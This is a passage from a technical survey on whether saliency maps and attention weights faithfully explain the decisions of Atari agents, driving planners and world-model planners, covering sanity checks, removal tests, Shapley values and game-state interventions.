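where Q is the predicted human map, P is the agent's map and the sum runs over all pixels. (The actual formula includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) This is fairer to the agent, because people can keep track of things without looking at them.

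The average correlation with human gaze was 0.17 for untrained networks and 0.32 for trained ones. As agents learned, their likeness to human gaze rose with their scores, with an average correlation of 0.81. Likeness to a simple map of motion correlated much less with scores, at 0.40, so the link between gaze likeness and scores isn't just due to everything changing during training.

The correlation with human gaze is still not evidence that the agents use what people look at. More than half of the final correlation was there before training, since even a random network reacts to bright, distinct shapes. People also look at things for reasons an agent may not share. In Breakout, agents trained to value the distant future highly had maps that highlighted the number of lives left, which people rarely look at. Those agents may well have used that display, but a comparison with gaze would score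 them lower for it.

In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' maps were more human-like in the frames just before the agent lost a life than in ordinary frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, they were less human-like. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the agents saw the danger but chose badly in the first two games, and failed to notice it in the third. It is hard to tell these failures apart from the maps, though, because a blur map measures how much blurring part of the frame changes the agent's preferences over actions. If an agent detects a ghost but has not learned to react to it, the ghost will still appear dark on the map. Guo and colleagues recommend using such maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game.

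### Scrambling the trained weights

A map meant to explain a trained network should change if the network's training is undone. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in two ways. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map after each step. Second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised the labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

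Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This popular variant discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces crisp pictures. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using the network.

Multiplying the gradient by the input causes a subtler problem. Suppose a network takes two pixels as input and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient is (w₁, w₂), which depends only on the weights, but the product is (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If the second pixel is black, so that x₂ = 0, its entry in the product is zero whatever the weights are. On a picture with a black background, the product therefore always traces the objects. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps still looked right after they had scrambled several blocks of layers, although the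 signs of the values had become random. Most Atari games have dark backgrounds, so the same problem applies to them.

Passing these tests is limited evidence that a method works, because the outcome depends on the pictures, as Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If an image contains a single digit on an empty background, a random network and a trained one may both react to the digit, and a good method would then draw the same map for both. They made images that each combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation now passed, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for a random one. They concluded that the check may be too weak to tell good methods from bad.

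Researchers still use the weight-randomization test, mostly as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls it "a complementary diagnostic tool" and acknowledges its known shortcomings. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also ran it on image classifiers and found that some methods still keep part of their map when every weight is random. For one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomization was 0.34. The same paper found that two networks can produce similar maps for an image even when their calculations differ.

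The profiles of Beylier and colleagues also use layer-wise relevance propagation, but with a different rule. They include a partial check on the method. Each training curve starts with an untrained network and uses the same 50 inputs throughout, so the curves would have been flat if the method had ignored the network's weights.

*Interpretability in Action* (2024) examined VPT, a learned agent that plays Minecraft. Its gradient and SmoothGrad maps passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests. The maps highlighted the tree while the agent chopped logs, which seems sensible, but they also highlighted an inventory slot when the agent had just opened an empty inventory. The maps may well depend on what VPT learned, but we can't tell from that what the highlighted slot contributed to its next move.

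### What the check would mean for a selection map

Suppose someone applied the first test to the Conscious Planning agent and scrambled every part that runs after the selector: the simulator, the predictor of endings, the integrator and the value estimator. These parts run too late to affect the first selection map, so for a given grid and action the map would stay exactly the same and would fail by Adebayo and colleagues' standard.

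Despite the failure, the map would still correctly show what the selector picked. But the same map fits a planner that predicts the game almost perfectly and one whose predictions are noise, so we can't use it to learn what the rest of the planner does with the selected objects. Scrambling the selector itself would be a more useful check. If a random selector also often picked the agent's own cell, for instance because that cell's encoding stands out from the floor's, we should attribute less of how often the trained selector picks that cell to training.

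### Testing map methods on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied these tests to game-playing agents. They compared five saliency map methods that alter the input image, using DQN agents for four Atari games and 1,000 states per game.

Most methods did well in the scrambling test. The exception was the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. That layer turns the network's internal summary into a score for each action, so a faithful map should depend on it.

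A short calculation shows how this can happen. Blurring a region changes the last hidden layer by some vector δ. The output layer multiplies this by a matrix W, so the scores change by Wδ and the map shows ½‖Wδ‖². If the entries of W are random, with mean zero and variance σ², this averages ½mσ²‖δ‖² for m actions. The scrambled network's map therefore tends to rank regions by how much they disturb the hidden layer, regardless of how that affects the actions, and a trained network's map may rank them in a similar order. For a single action, the change is w · δ, where w is one row of W. This depends on the direction of δ as well as its length, so new weights produce a new map. When Huber and colleagues changed the method to consider only the chosen action, its dependence on the output layer rose sharply. Replacing the blur with black circles barely changed that dependence.

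Guo and colleagues used the original blur method, so their maps may partly show what the network responds to in general rather than what affects its choice. This further weakens the gaze comparison.

The second test asks whether the bright pixels matter most to the agent. Huber and colleagues start with a picture that is entirely black or entirely random noise. They then uncover the true picture 84 pixels at a time, in the order of the map's brightness, and record the agent's output at each step. If the map is good, the output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. They track two outputs. One is Q for the chosen action, scaled so that the full picture gives 1. The other is the advantage,

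A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, ·) over all actions,

which shows how much better the chosen action is than the others. An object that raises every Q by the same amount, as a sign that the game is going well might, affects the first output and not the second.

These are the average results for Ms. Pac-Man, and higher values are better. The SARFA method is designed to pick out what favours one action over the others.

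| Map | Q, black start | Q, noise start | Advantage, black start | Advantage, noise start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering patches in black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Covering patches in grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA with black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Changing the patches from black to grey makes the best map on one test do worse than a random map, and has the reverse effect on another test. A patch shows only how the agent reacts to that colour, and a test that starts with a black screen favours maps made with black patches. No single method does best for both outputs. In an earlier version of the study (2021), Huber and colleagues noted that none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the displayed score, while maps from the other methods regularly did. The score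 is useful for judging how well the game is going but of little use for deciding where to move.

For Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps even beat every method in its original setting when the test starts from noise and uses advantage as the output. This result may be due as much to the test as to the maps. A half-uncovered picture full of noise is unlike anything the agent saw in training, so its reactions to such pictures need not reflect how it plays. The problem also occurs in other fields. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, warns that scores of this kind depend on the size of the disturbed regions, what replaces them and which output the researcher measures.

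None of these tests can check a map against how the network really works, because that isn't known. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can compute gradients through a machine whose workings are fully known. Their version reproduces the original emulator's memory and screen exactly in all 64 games they tested.

In Space Invaders, pushing the joystick to the right moves the player's cannon. But the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number and a tiny push doesn't change it. A gradient map would wrongly suggest that the joystick has no effect. When Maier and colleagues replaced the sudden jump with a smooth approximation, the whole map fell on the cannon. They have not yet used the console to rank saliency methods, and the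 system includes no learned agent. This example shows that a standard method can miss an obvious cause in a real machine, but we don't yet know how often this happens inside trained agents.

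## Hiding objects from the planner

Researchers can test whether a planner relies on a highlighted object by hiding it. They rank the objects by their weight on the map, hide some of them, run the planner again, and measure how much its prediction, plan or performance changes. This removal test changes what the planner receives but not the game itself.

### Dropping the top-ranked objects or keeping only those

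A removal test can run in two directions, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, named comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They worked with networks that classify texts and mark the words behind each verdict. Let m(x) be the probability the network gives to its original verdict on the full input x, and let r be the marked part. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r) and sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

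In the lava grid, m could be the predicted probability that the episode ends. Suppose the agent considers stepping into lava, the model predicts an ending with probability 0.95, and the map highlights the agent's own cell and the lava cell. If the probability drops to 0.05 when those two cells are hidden, comprehensiveness is 0.90. If it is 0.93 when only those two are visible, sufficiency is 0.02. Both scores are good, since a map should have high comprehensiveness and sufficiency close to zero.

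If hiding the top-ranked objects changes the prediction a lot, the planner probably uses at least one of them. If nothing changes, either the planner doesn't use them or other objects supply the same information. Keeping only the top-ranked objects shows whether they are enough to produce the same plan. It doesn't show that the planner normally ignores the rest, or that it uses every object kept, since a map that highlights all 64 cells would also pass this test. In both tests, researchers should also hide the same number of randomly chosen objects for comparison.

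Testing the Conscious Planning agent's selected set requires hiding the object inside the transition model rather than in the observation. Replacing lava with floor in the observation also changes the input to the value estimator, so the agent might choose a new route even if its transition model never used the lava cell.

Even then, top-k attention fills the blocked cell's place with another cell. In the earlier example with k = 2, the agent's own cell had a weight of 0.62 and the lava cell 0.38. If a researcher blocks the lava cell, the goal takes its place with a weight of 0.18, and the agent's own cell rises to 0.82. Any change in the prediction could come from the missing lava, the added goal or the larger weight on the agent's cell. A cleaner test would keep the original weights and replace only the lava cell's value vector with that of a floor cell.

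### An expert driver with one vehicle in view

In *PlanT*, Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) used the "keep only" direction to score the attention of a planner of the same name, which drives a car in the CARLA simulator. Its objects are the surrounding vehicles and segments of the route ahead, and it outputs a short series of points for the car to follow. It learned by imitating the path of a rule-based expert driver, not by reinforcement learning.

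PlanT has ordinary soft attention and no selector. To rank the vehicles, Renz and colleagues added up the attention weights from all layers and heads at the position from which the network computes its path. At each moment they ran PlanT without letting it steer, took the top-ranked vehicle, and had the rule-based expert drive with only that vehicle as input. They called the result the Relative Filtered Driving Score:

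RFDS = 100 × DS(expert, top-ranked vehicle only) / DS(expert, all vehicles).

DS is CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. An RFDS of 100 means the expert drives as well with one vehicle in view as with all of them.

Renz and colleagues compared PlanT with a simple distance rule and with PlanCNN, a planner that receives the scene as an image. PlanCNN has no attention weights, so they deleted one vehicle at a time from its input and ranked the vehicles by how far the predicted path moved.

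| How the vehicle is chosen | RFDS |
|---|---|
| Closest vehicle | 29.13 ± 0.54 |
| PlanCNN, by removal | 82.83 ± 6.79 |
| PlanT, by attention | 96.82 ± 2.12 |

PlanT's attention weights clearly depend on more than which vehicle is nearest. In one example, two nearby vehicles are driving away quickly, and the highest weight is on a vehicle beyond them that PlanT would hit if it did not brake. But in another example, the highest weight is on a vehicle close behind rather than on the one that matters.

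The comparison with PlanCNN is harder to interpret because both the planner and the ranking method differ. PlanT may rank vehicles better because it is a better planner, or because attention is a better way to rank them than removal. Renz and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by also ranking PlanT's vehicles by removal.

More importantly, the expert drives in this test. A high score shows that PlanT's top-ranked vehicle is usually the one the expert needs, but not that PlanT uses it. The attention weights and the RFDS could stay the same even if PlanT's later layers discarded all information about that vehicle.

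The protocol also suits this expert, which brakes for a single vehicle at a time. The choice of vehicle can change from moment to moment, so the expert rarely needs more than one at once. When no vehicle matters, picking an irrelevant one does no harm.

### Removing objects from PlanT 2.0's own input

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured how the planner itself responds when an object is hidden from it. They used *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), a successor to PlanT that also takes pedestrians, traffic lights, stop signs and construction obstacles as input.

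In each scene, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed one object, had PlanT 2.0 plan again, put the object back and went on to the next. They defined an object's relevance as

R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, Δp / 1.5 m),

where Δv is the change in planned speed and Δp is the average distance between the points of the old and new paths. An object is relevant if R is greater than 1. Suppose that removing a slow car raises the planned speed by 3 m/s and moves the path by 0.6 metres. The two ratios are 1.5 and 0.4, so R is 1.5 and the car is relevant.

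The two constants correct for the planner's sensitivity to the order of its objects. PlanT 2.0 receives them as a list, and shuffling the list changes the plan even though the scene is the same. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and set each constant at the 99th percentile. This filters out most of the noise, but an object whose removal changes the speed by 1.9 m/s (about 7 km/h) also counts as irrelevant if the path stays much the same.

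Three ways of turning attention weights into a ranking were tested. Using only the last layer gave the lowest coverage and precision at every cut-off. Adding up the weights from all layers and heads, as Renz and colleagues had done, gave the highest coverage. Attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' weights together to follow information through the network, was more precise than adding them up but missed more relevant objects.

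None of the three reached full coverage. In the earlier figures by type of road, the summed weights usually found the relevant object when there was only one, but only about half of the relevant objects when there were two. Their precision was low, falling to 18.5 per cent on straight roads with several lanes when the method picked out two objects.

These results look much worse than an RFDS of 97, but the two studies measured different things:

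| | Renz and colleagues | Lusvarghi and Gozalvez |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that supplies the attention | PlanT | PlanT 2.0 |
| Objects hidden | All vehicles except the top-ranked one | One object at a time |
| Planner that responds | Rule-based expert | PlanT 2.0 |
| Measure | Driving score over whole routes | Change in planned speed or path in a single scene |
| Effect of picking an irrelevant object | None, if no vehicle matters | Lowers precision |

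In the scene where two slow vehicles block both lanes, attention picks out only the one in the agent's own lane, so coverage is 50 per cent. An expert given only that vehicle would still brake for it, and the other vehicle could become top-ranked a moment later, so the driving score might barely drop. The studies also partly agree, since both find that attention usually picks out the right object when only one matters.

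Renz and colleagues present PlanT's attention weights as explanations of its decisions, but Lusvarghi and Gozalvez find that objects with high weights often have little effect on PlanT 2.0's decisions. Theirs is the more direct test because the same network supplies the weights and the plan. Their result doesn't prove that the original PlanT had the same problem.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that the training is the cause. The expert that PlanT 2.0 imitates sets its speed by the object directly ahead, so the network may have learned to attend to that object in general. On a single-lane road this gives high coverage, because the vehicle ahead is the only one that matters. It also gives low precision, because a vehicle ahead driving fast enough has no effect on the plan.

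### Two lava cells on the same path

Removing one object at a time can make relevant objects look irrelevant. Take the earlier example in which the goal is seven steps straight ahead and lava on the third cell forces the agent to go around, and add lava on the fifth cell. The value of the best path depends on which lava is present:

| Lava in the row | Moves | Value of the best path |
|---|---|---|
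| Third and fifth cells | 12 | 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895 |
| Third cell only | 12 | 0.895 |
| Fifth cell only | 12 | 0.895 |
| None | 7 | 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941 |

Hiding just one of the lava cells doesn't change the agent's plan, because the other still blocks the path, but hiding both makes the agent plan to go straight ahead. A test that hides one cell at a time would therefore score both as irrelevant, and a selection map that highlighted them would be marked wrong on both.

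The same thing can happen in traffic. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two pedestrians in front of a car, where removing one doesn't let the car move. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car waiting to turn left while two others approach, either of which is enough to make it wait. Its method therefore starts from an empty road and adds one object at a time, so that each approaching car is found relevant.

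In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez went back to removing objects one at a time. Some of the objects that lowered attention's precision may therefore have been redundant rather than irrelevant. Redundancy is most likely at intersections, where several vehicles can block the same turn. It is less likely to explain the low precision on single-lane straight roads, where the car ahead normally determines the speed by itself.

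Adding objects one at a time can also miss objects that matter. In the example with two slow vehicles side by side, the one in the neighbouring lane matters because it prevents the agent from overtaking the other. On an otherwise empty road, it would probably not affect the plan.

Shapley values handle both cases. To compute them, researchers consider every order in which the objects could enter the scene, record how much the result changes when each object arrives, and average those changes for each object. In the lava example, whichever cell comes first lowers the value by 0.046, and the second has no effect. Each cell comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of −0.023.

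| Method | Lava on third cell | Lava on fifth cell | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one at a time to a grid without lava | −0.046 | −0.046 | −0.092 |
| Shapley value | −0.023 | −0.023 | −0.046 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the actual effect of the two cells together. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same point about networks in general. If two parts of the input do the same job and only one is needed, removing either one alone has no effect, so both score zero, but their Shapley values are equal and nonzero.

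The drawback is the amount of computation. Removing one object at a time takes 64 extra runs in the grid, and removing every pair takes 2,016. Exact Shapley values require a result for every subset of the 64 cells, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ results. Testing pairs would reveal the two lava cells here, but not three that block the same path. Researchers can instead test groups of objects that they have reason to think are redundant, such as all the lava in one row.

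### Scenes unlike anything in training

Redundancy can hide an object's effect, but a removal test can also produce an effect that has little to do with the object. As with the half-uncovered Atari pictures, the network may react to how strange the altered scene is. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raises this problem for tests on image classifiers. When a classifier gets worse after part of an image is removed, the cause may be the lost information or the unnatural gap.

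In the lava grid, replacing one lava cell with floor is fairly safe, because the resulting layout could have occurred in training. Keeping only four cells and turning the rest into floor is riskier. If 40 cells could each hold lava with probability 0.35, a random layout would have no lava with probability 0.65⁴⁰, or about 1 in 30 million. The agent trained for only 2.5 million moves, so it would almost certainly never have seen such a grid. Covering the hidden cells with a special blank symbol would be worse, since the encoder would have no trained vector for it.

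A planner can behave erratically in unfamiliar situations. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested PlanT 2.0 in a scene where a parked car is about to pull out in front of the agent. As they moved the agent closer to the car, PlanT 2.0 planned to drive more slowly, as it should. When the agent was less than 6 metres away, PlanT 2.0 planned a normal speed of 36 km/h and hit the car. They attribute this to the training data, in which the parked car never pulled out this late. If a removal test puts the planner in an equally unfamiliar situation, we can learn little about the hidden object from a large change in the plan.

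Roelofs and colleagues found signs of this problem on a larger scale. They studied networks that forecast a self-driving car's path from recordings of real traffic. Five people looked at each scene and marked the road users that might influence the car, and a road user counted as relevant if any of the five had marked it. Only 13 per cent did on average. The researchers then deleted road users and measured how much the forecast error changed, averaged over all the networks:

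| Deleted from the scene | Average change in forecast error |
|---|---|
| All relevant road users | 0.145 m |
| All irrelevant road users | 0.131 m |
| Irrelevant road users, as many as there are relevant ones | 0.051 m |

Deleting all the irrelevant road users had almost as large an effect as deleting all the relevant ones. When the researchers controlled for number by deleting equally many of each, deleting the relevant ones had almost three times the effect.

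Roelofs and colleagues offer several explanations for the large effect of irrelevant road users. Nearly empty scenes may be rare in the training data. The networks may also use parked cars to work out where the road is, although they receive a map. In that case, the networks do use cars that people consider irrelevant. We can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the change alone.

One remedy, used in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, is to hide the top-ranked inputs throughout the training data, train a new network, and compare it with one trained after hiding random inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as one of the more defensible tests, but one that takes a lot of computation because every measurement requires training a new network.

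Retraining shows whether the hidden inputs contained information that a network needs, not whether the original network used them. In the earlier example, an agent relied on a blue tile that happened to lie on the safer side of the grid. An agent trained without the tile could learn to look for lava instead and play just as well. The retraining test would make the tile seem unimportant, although the original agent depended on it.

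*What Do They See?* (2026) keeps the original network and makes the altered scene more natural. It removes one object at a time from photographs of traffic and fills the gap with realistic background, so that the network does not react to a black patch or a blur. The scene may still be odd in other ways. For example, removing a pedestrian from a crossing can leave cars stopped there for no visible reason.

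### Planning with half of an image

Another option is to train the planner on incomplete scenes from the start. Chun, Jeong and Kim (2025), in *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning*, did this with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. The model receives the scene as a set of tokens, vectors that each describe one small patch of an image, and these play the role of objects. During training, they split the tokens at random into two groups and allowed attention only within each group, so the model learned to predict without the full set.

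Chun and colleagues wanted to make planning faster, but their experiments also serve as "keep only" removal tests. They dropped various shares of the tokens in six simulated tasks and compared several ways of choosing which to keep. Keeping tokens at random gave an average success rate of 66.7 per cent, compared with 64.0 per cent for choosing them by the world model's attention and 63.0 per cent for choosing them by the image encoder's attention.

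Redundancy explains part of this result. In a maze task, the planner succeeded in 79.2 per cent of attempts with the half of the tokens that the image encoder attended to most, and in 63.7 per cent with the other half. Selecting tokens by attention can also leave out a whole region that looks unimportant at the start. If an object later moves there, the planner cannot distinguish between candidate actions. When the planner had only the image as input in a task that required getting around a wall, it succeeded in 58.3 per cent of attempts with random tokens and 21.7 per cent with tokens chosen by attention.

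In *Sparse Planning in Visual World Models via Cost Gradients*, Xu and Grefenstette (2026) took world models trained on complete images and gave them half of the image tokens at planning time. Their planner receives pictures of the current scene and the goal, each divided into 256 tokens. It simulates 300 candidate action sequences and calculates the planning cost of each, which is the distance between the predicted result and the goal. It repeats this 30 times with candidates similar to the best ones so far.

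Their method, CostGrad, ranks tokens by how strongly a tiny change in each would affect the cost. The score for token j is

sⱼ = ‖∂C/∂zⱼ‖, with C = ‖f(z, a₀) − g‖²,

where z is the set of tokens, f the model's prediction after a neutral action a₀, and g the goal. The planner keeps the 128 tokens with the highest scores.

An obvious alternative is to use the model's prediction error, which compares f with the actual next scene z′ instead of the goal. If Gⱼ is the derivative of the prediction with respect to token j, the two gradients are

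2Gⱼᵀ(f − g) for the planning cost and 2Gⱼᵀ(f − z′) for the prediction error.

When the prediction is perfect, f equals z′, so the second gradient is zero for every token and can't be used to rank them. The first gradient is usually nonzero, because the next scene is rarely the goal. In PushT, for example, the planner has to push a T-shaped block into position. The block moves predictably, so its prediction error is low even though it is central to the task.

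Xu and Grefenstette compared the methods on four tasks. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts:

| Tokens kept | PointMaze | Wall | PushT | MetaWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 88.2 | 84.7 | 62.4 | 58.7 | 73.5 |
| 128, by planning cost | 86.2 | 92.0 | 65.2 | 65.6 | 77.3 |
| 128, by attention | 86.7 | 67.3 | 62.0 | 44.8 | 65.2 |
| 128, by prediction error | 76.8 | 67.2 | 41.3 | 51.4 | 59.2 |
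| 128, at random | 77.0 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 46.9 | 58.1 |

Selecting by attention worked about as well as selecting by planning cost on PointMaze and nearly as well on PushT, but no better than selecting at random on Wall and MetaWorld. Compared with using the full image, random selection did much worse here than in Chun and colleagues' work, probably because these models were never trained with missing tokens.

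Attention also varied between models that predicted equally well. Xu and Grefenstette trained three models for the Wall task from different random seeds and found no meaningful difference in their prediction error. They measured the agreement between two selections as the number of tokens in both, divided by the number in at least one. For attention-based selections of 128 tokens, agreement averaged 0.44, or about 78 shared tokens. Two random selections of that size would share about 64 and score 0.33, so the models agreed only slightly more than chance. Success with the attention-based selections varied by 50 percentage points. For selections based on the planning cost, agreement was above 0.82, or at least 115 shared tokens.

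This is a practical version of the argument from alternative weights in the dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. Training for accurate predictions did not determine where these models attend, so their attention maps may be weak evidence of what the task requires. A selector trained together with its planner might be more consistent, but that would need to be tested separately.

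Planning with fewer tokens even beat planning with all of them on three tasks, although the model is unlikely to predict better with less information. Xu and Grefenstette point out that dropping a token removes it from the model's input and also stops the cost from comparing that part of the image with the goal. If the background adds noise to the comparison, leaving it out helps the planner even when the predictions get worse. Success in this test therefore doesn't show that the model's predictions depended only on the kept tokens.

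The result also depends on how the model takes in the action. In one version, the action adjusts every token in every layer. In another, the action is attached to each token once, at the input. The two versions did equally well on the Wall task with the full image, but not with half of it:

| Tokens kept | Action in every layer | Action at the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| 128 with the highest planning-cost scores | 92.0% | 80.0% |
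| 128 at random | 67.0% | 80.2% |
| 128 with the lowest planning-cost scores | 0 of 60 attempts | 1 of 96 attempts |

For the version with the action at the input, the planning-cost ranking does separate useful tokens from useless ones, since planning almost always failed with the lowest-ranked tokens. The second and third rows alone don't show this difference.

Xu and Grefenstette suspect that removing tokens disturbs how the version with the action at the input responds to actions. They measured how much an action changed the prediction for each kept token, then compared the pattern across tokens with that for the full image. In the version with the action in every layer, keeping the top-ranked tokens distorted this pattern only 0.29 times as much as keeping random ones. With the action at the input, it distorted the pattern 1.33 times as much. Replacing 80 per cent of the top-ranked tokens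 with random ones reduced the distortion to about the level of a random selection, but planning then beat random selection in only two of three trained models. The disturbance may therefore help explain why the top-ranked tokens did no better than random ones, but it doesn't fully explain the result.

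## Changing the game and watching both map and behaviour

Researchers can also change the game itself instead of hiding objects from the planner. They move a wall, stop an opponent or edit the score, let the game draw the new scene, and record both the map and what the agent does. Researchers who did this in Atari games found that an agent's play can collapse while its maps still look sensible.

### Editing the state instead of the picture

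A video game stores its current state, such as the position of every object, and draws each frame from it. Adding a blur or a grey patch to the finished frame may create a picture that no state of the game would produce. Atrey and colleagues instead edited the state using Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games that lets researchers set any part of it. The game then draws the frame by its usual rules, so the agent can't be reacting to a blur or an unnatural gap.

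Editing the state reduces the problem of unfamiliar scenes but doesn't remove it, because the new state may still be one that ordinary play never reaches. For example, a Breakout wall doesn't normally slide sideways.

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they change. The last column of the table applies their classes to the question of whether an agent avoids lava directly ahead.

| Class | What changes | Their example | Example in the lava grid |
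|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Pixels only | Noise too faint for people to notice | Blurring the lava cell |
| Semantics-preserving | Pixels and game state, but not the concept in question | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry | Mirroring the whole grid |
| Fat-hand | Pixels, game state and the concept in question | Teleporting the agent | Moving the agent to another cell |

Mirroring the grid keeps the lava in front of the agent, so an agent that avoids lava should still avoid it, turning left where it used to turn right. Moving the agent changes what lies ahead, but also its distance from the goal and the routes open to it. If it then behaves differently, we can't tell which change was responsible. Moving the agent is therefore a "fat-hand" intervention, a term from causal modelling for one that disturbs more than the researcher intended.

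The class depends on the question. For example, moving the agent would be a reasonable way to test whether it behaves differently near the edge of the grid.

### A tunnel in Breakout

Agents that play Breakout often clear a narrow tunnel through the bricks, so the ball gets behind the wall and bounces there. Researchers have taken this as evidence that the agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues found a frame in which the saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which seems to support this interpretation.

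If the agent recognises tunnels in general, the bright region of the map should move with the tunnel. When the researchers mirrored the wall, the pattern around the tunnel changed. They also shifted the wall sideways by various distances, and the tunnel became less bright when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. These shifts also changed the distance between the tunnel and the paddle, which was on the right of the screen, so they repeated the test with the ball and paddle on the far left. The brightness still depended on where the tunnel was.

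Atrey and colleagues conclude that location confounded the earlier interpretations of the map. The map lit up at about the time the tunnel appeared, but its brightness depended on the tunnel's position on the screen as well as on the tunnel itself. Their version of Breakout is deterministic, so the agent may have dug its tunnels in much the same place throughout training and never needed a general concept of a tunnel.

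This experiment tested the map more thoroughly than the behaviour. The claim was that the agent steers the ball towards tunnels, but the published results describe only how bright the tunnel was on the map after each change. An agent could aim at a moved tunnel even if the map around it looked different.

### The score display in Amidar

The next experiment, on the game Amidar, recorded both the maps and the agent's behaviour. Amidar resembles Pac-Man in that the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. In the maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player. Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward, or it might have memorised which move to make at each score.

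They changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 time steps, averaging over 50 samples. At each step they calculated how much the edited game differed from the original in accumulated reward and in the brightness of the score display on the map. They then correlated the two differences over time. A high correlation would mean that the map changes when the agent's play changes.

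| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and keeps falling | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes affected the total reward, usually because the agent died earlier, and the random scores and repeated resets clearly harmed performance. But the brightness of the score display stayed close to its level in the original game. The largest correlation in the table between differences in brightness and differences in reward is 0.286, so even there brightness accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the reward differences (0.286² ≈ 0.08).

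The paper's text says that all but one of the correlations for object maps are statistically insignificant, but its table shows that all but one are significant, the exception being the fixed score (p = 0.20). The p-values don't mean much either way. They are consistent with a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent, even though the reward accumulated by step 500 includes everything accumulated by step 499. The correlations are small, which is more informative than their p-values.

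The original map correctly suggested that the score display matters to the agent, since changing the display changed how the agent played. But the map could not show how the agent uses the score or which changes would harm its play. The results also count somewhat against the simplest form of the bookmark explanation, in which the agent looks up each move by the score. Such an agent should play badly when the score never changes, but Atrey and colleagues single out the unordered scores as the harmful ones.

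### Enemies near and far

In the same game, enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player, as one would expect if the agent watches for nearby threats. To check this, Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and correlated each enemy's distance from the player with its brightness. They then moved bright enemies closer or further away and measured the correlation again. A negative correlation means closer enemies are brighter.

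| Enemy | Object maps, observed | Object maps, moved | Blur maps, observed | Blur maps, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The correlation of −0.298 for the second enemy is probably a misprint for −0.0298. Its published p-value is 0.35, which matches a correlation of −0.0298 over 1,000 frames. A correlation of −0.298 would have a p-value close to zero, like that of the fourth enemy.

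In the blur maps, all five enemies were slightly brighter when closer, although distance accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation. Atrey and colleagues' claim that there is no correlation between distance and brightness is therefore a little too strong for these maps. When the researchers set the distance themselves, the relation nearly vanished. The first enemy, which also supplied the most data, is a possible exception (−0.126, p = 0.01). Distance itself seems to have little effect on brightness. The weak pattern in ordinary play may come from something that tends to accompany closeness, such as being in a particular part of the maze.

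This result is only about the maps, because the experiment didn't measure how the agent reacted to the enemies that had moved. The agent may avoid nearby enemies perfectly well. The experiment does show how easily viewers can see a pattern that is hardly there in a series of maps. The same risk applies to the 46 published claims in the paper's survey.

### Pong with a hidden opponent

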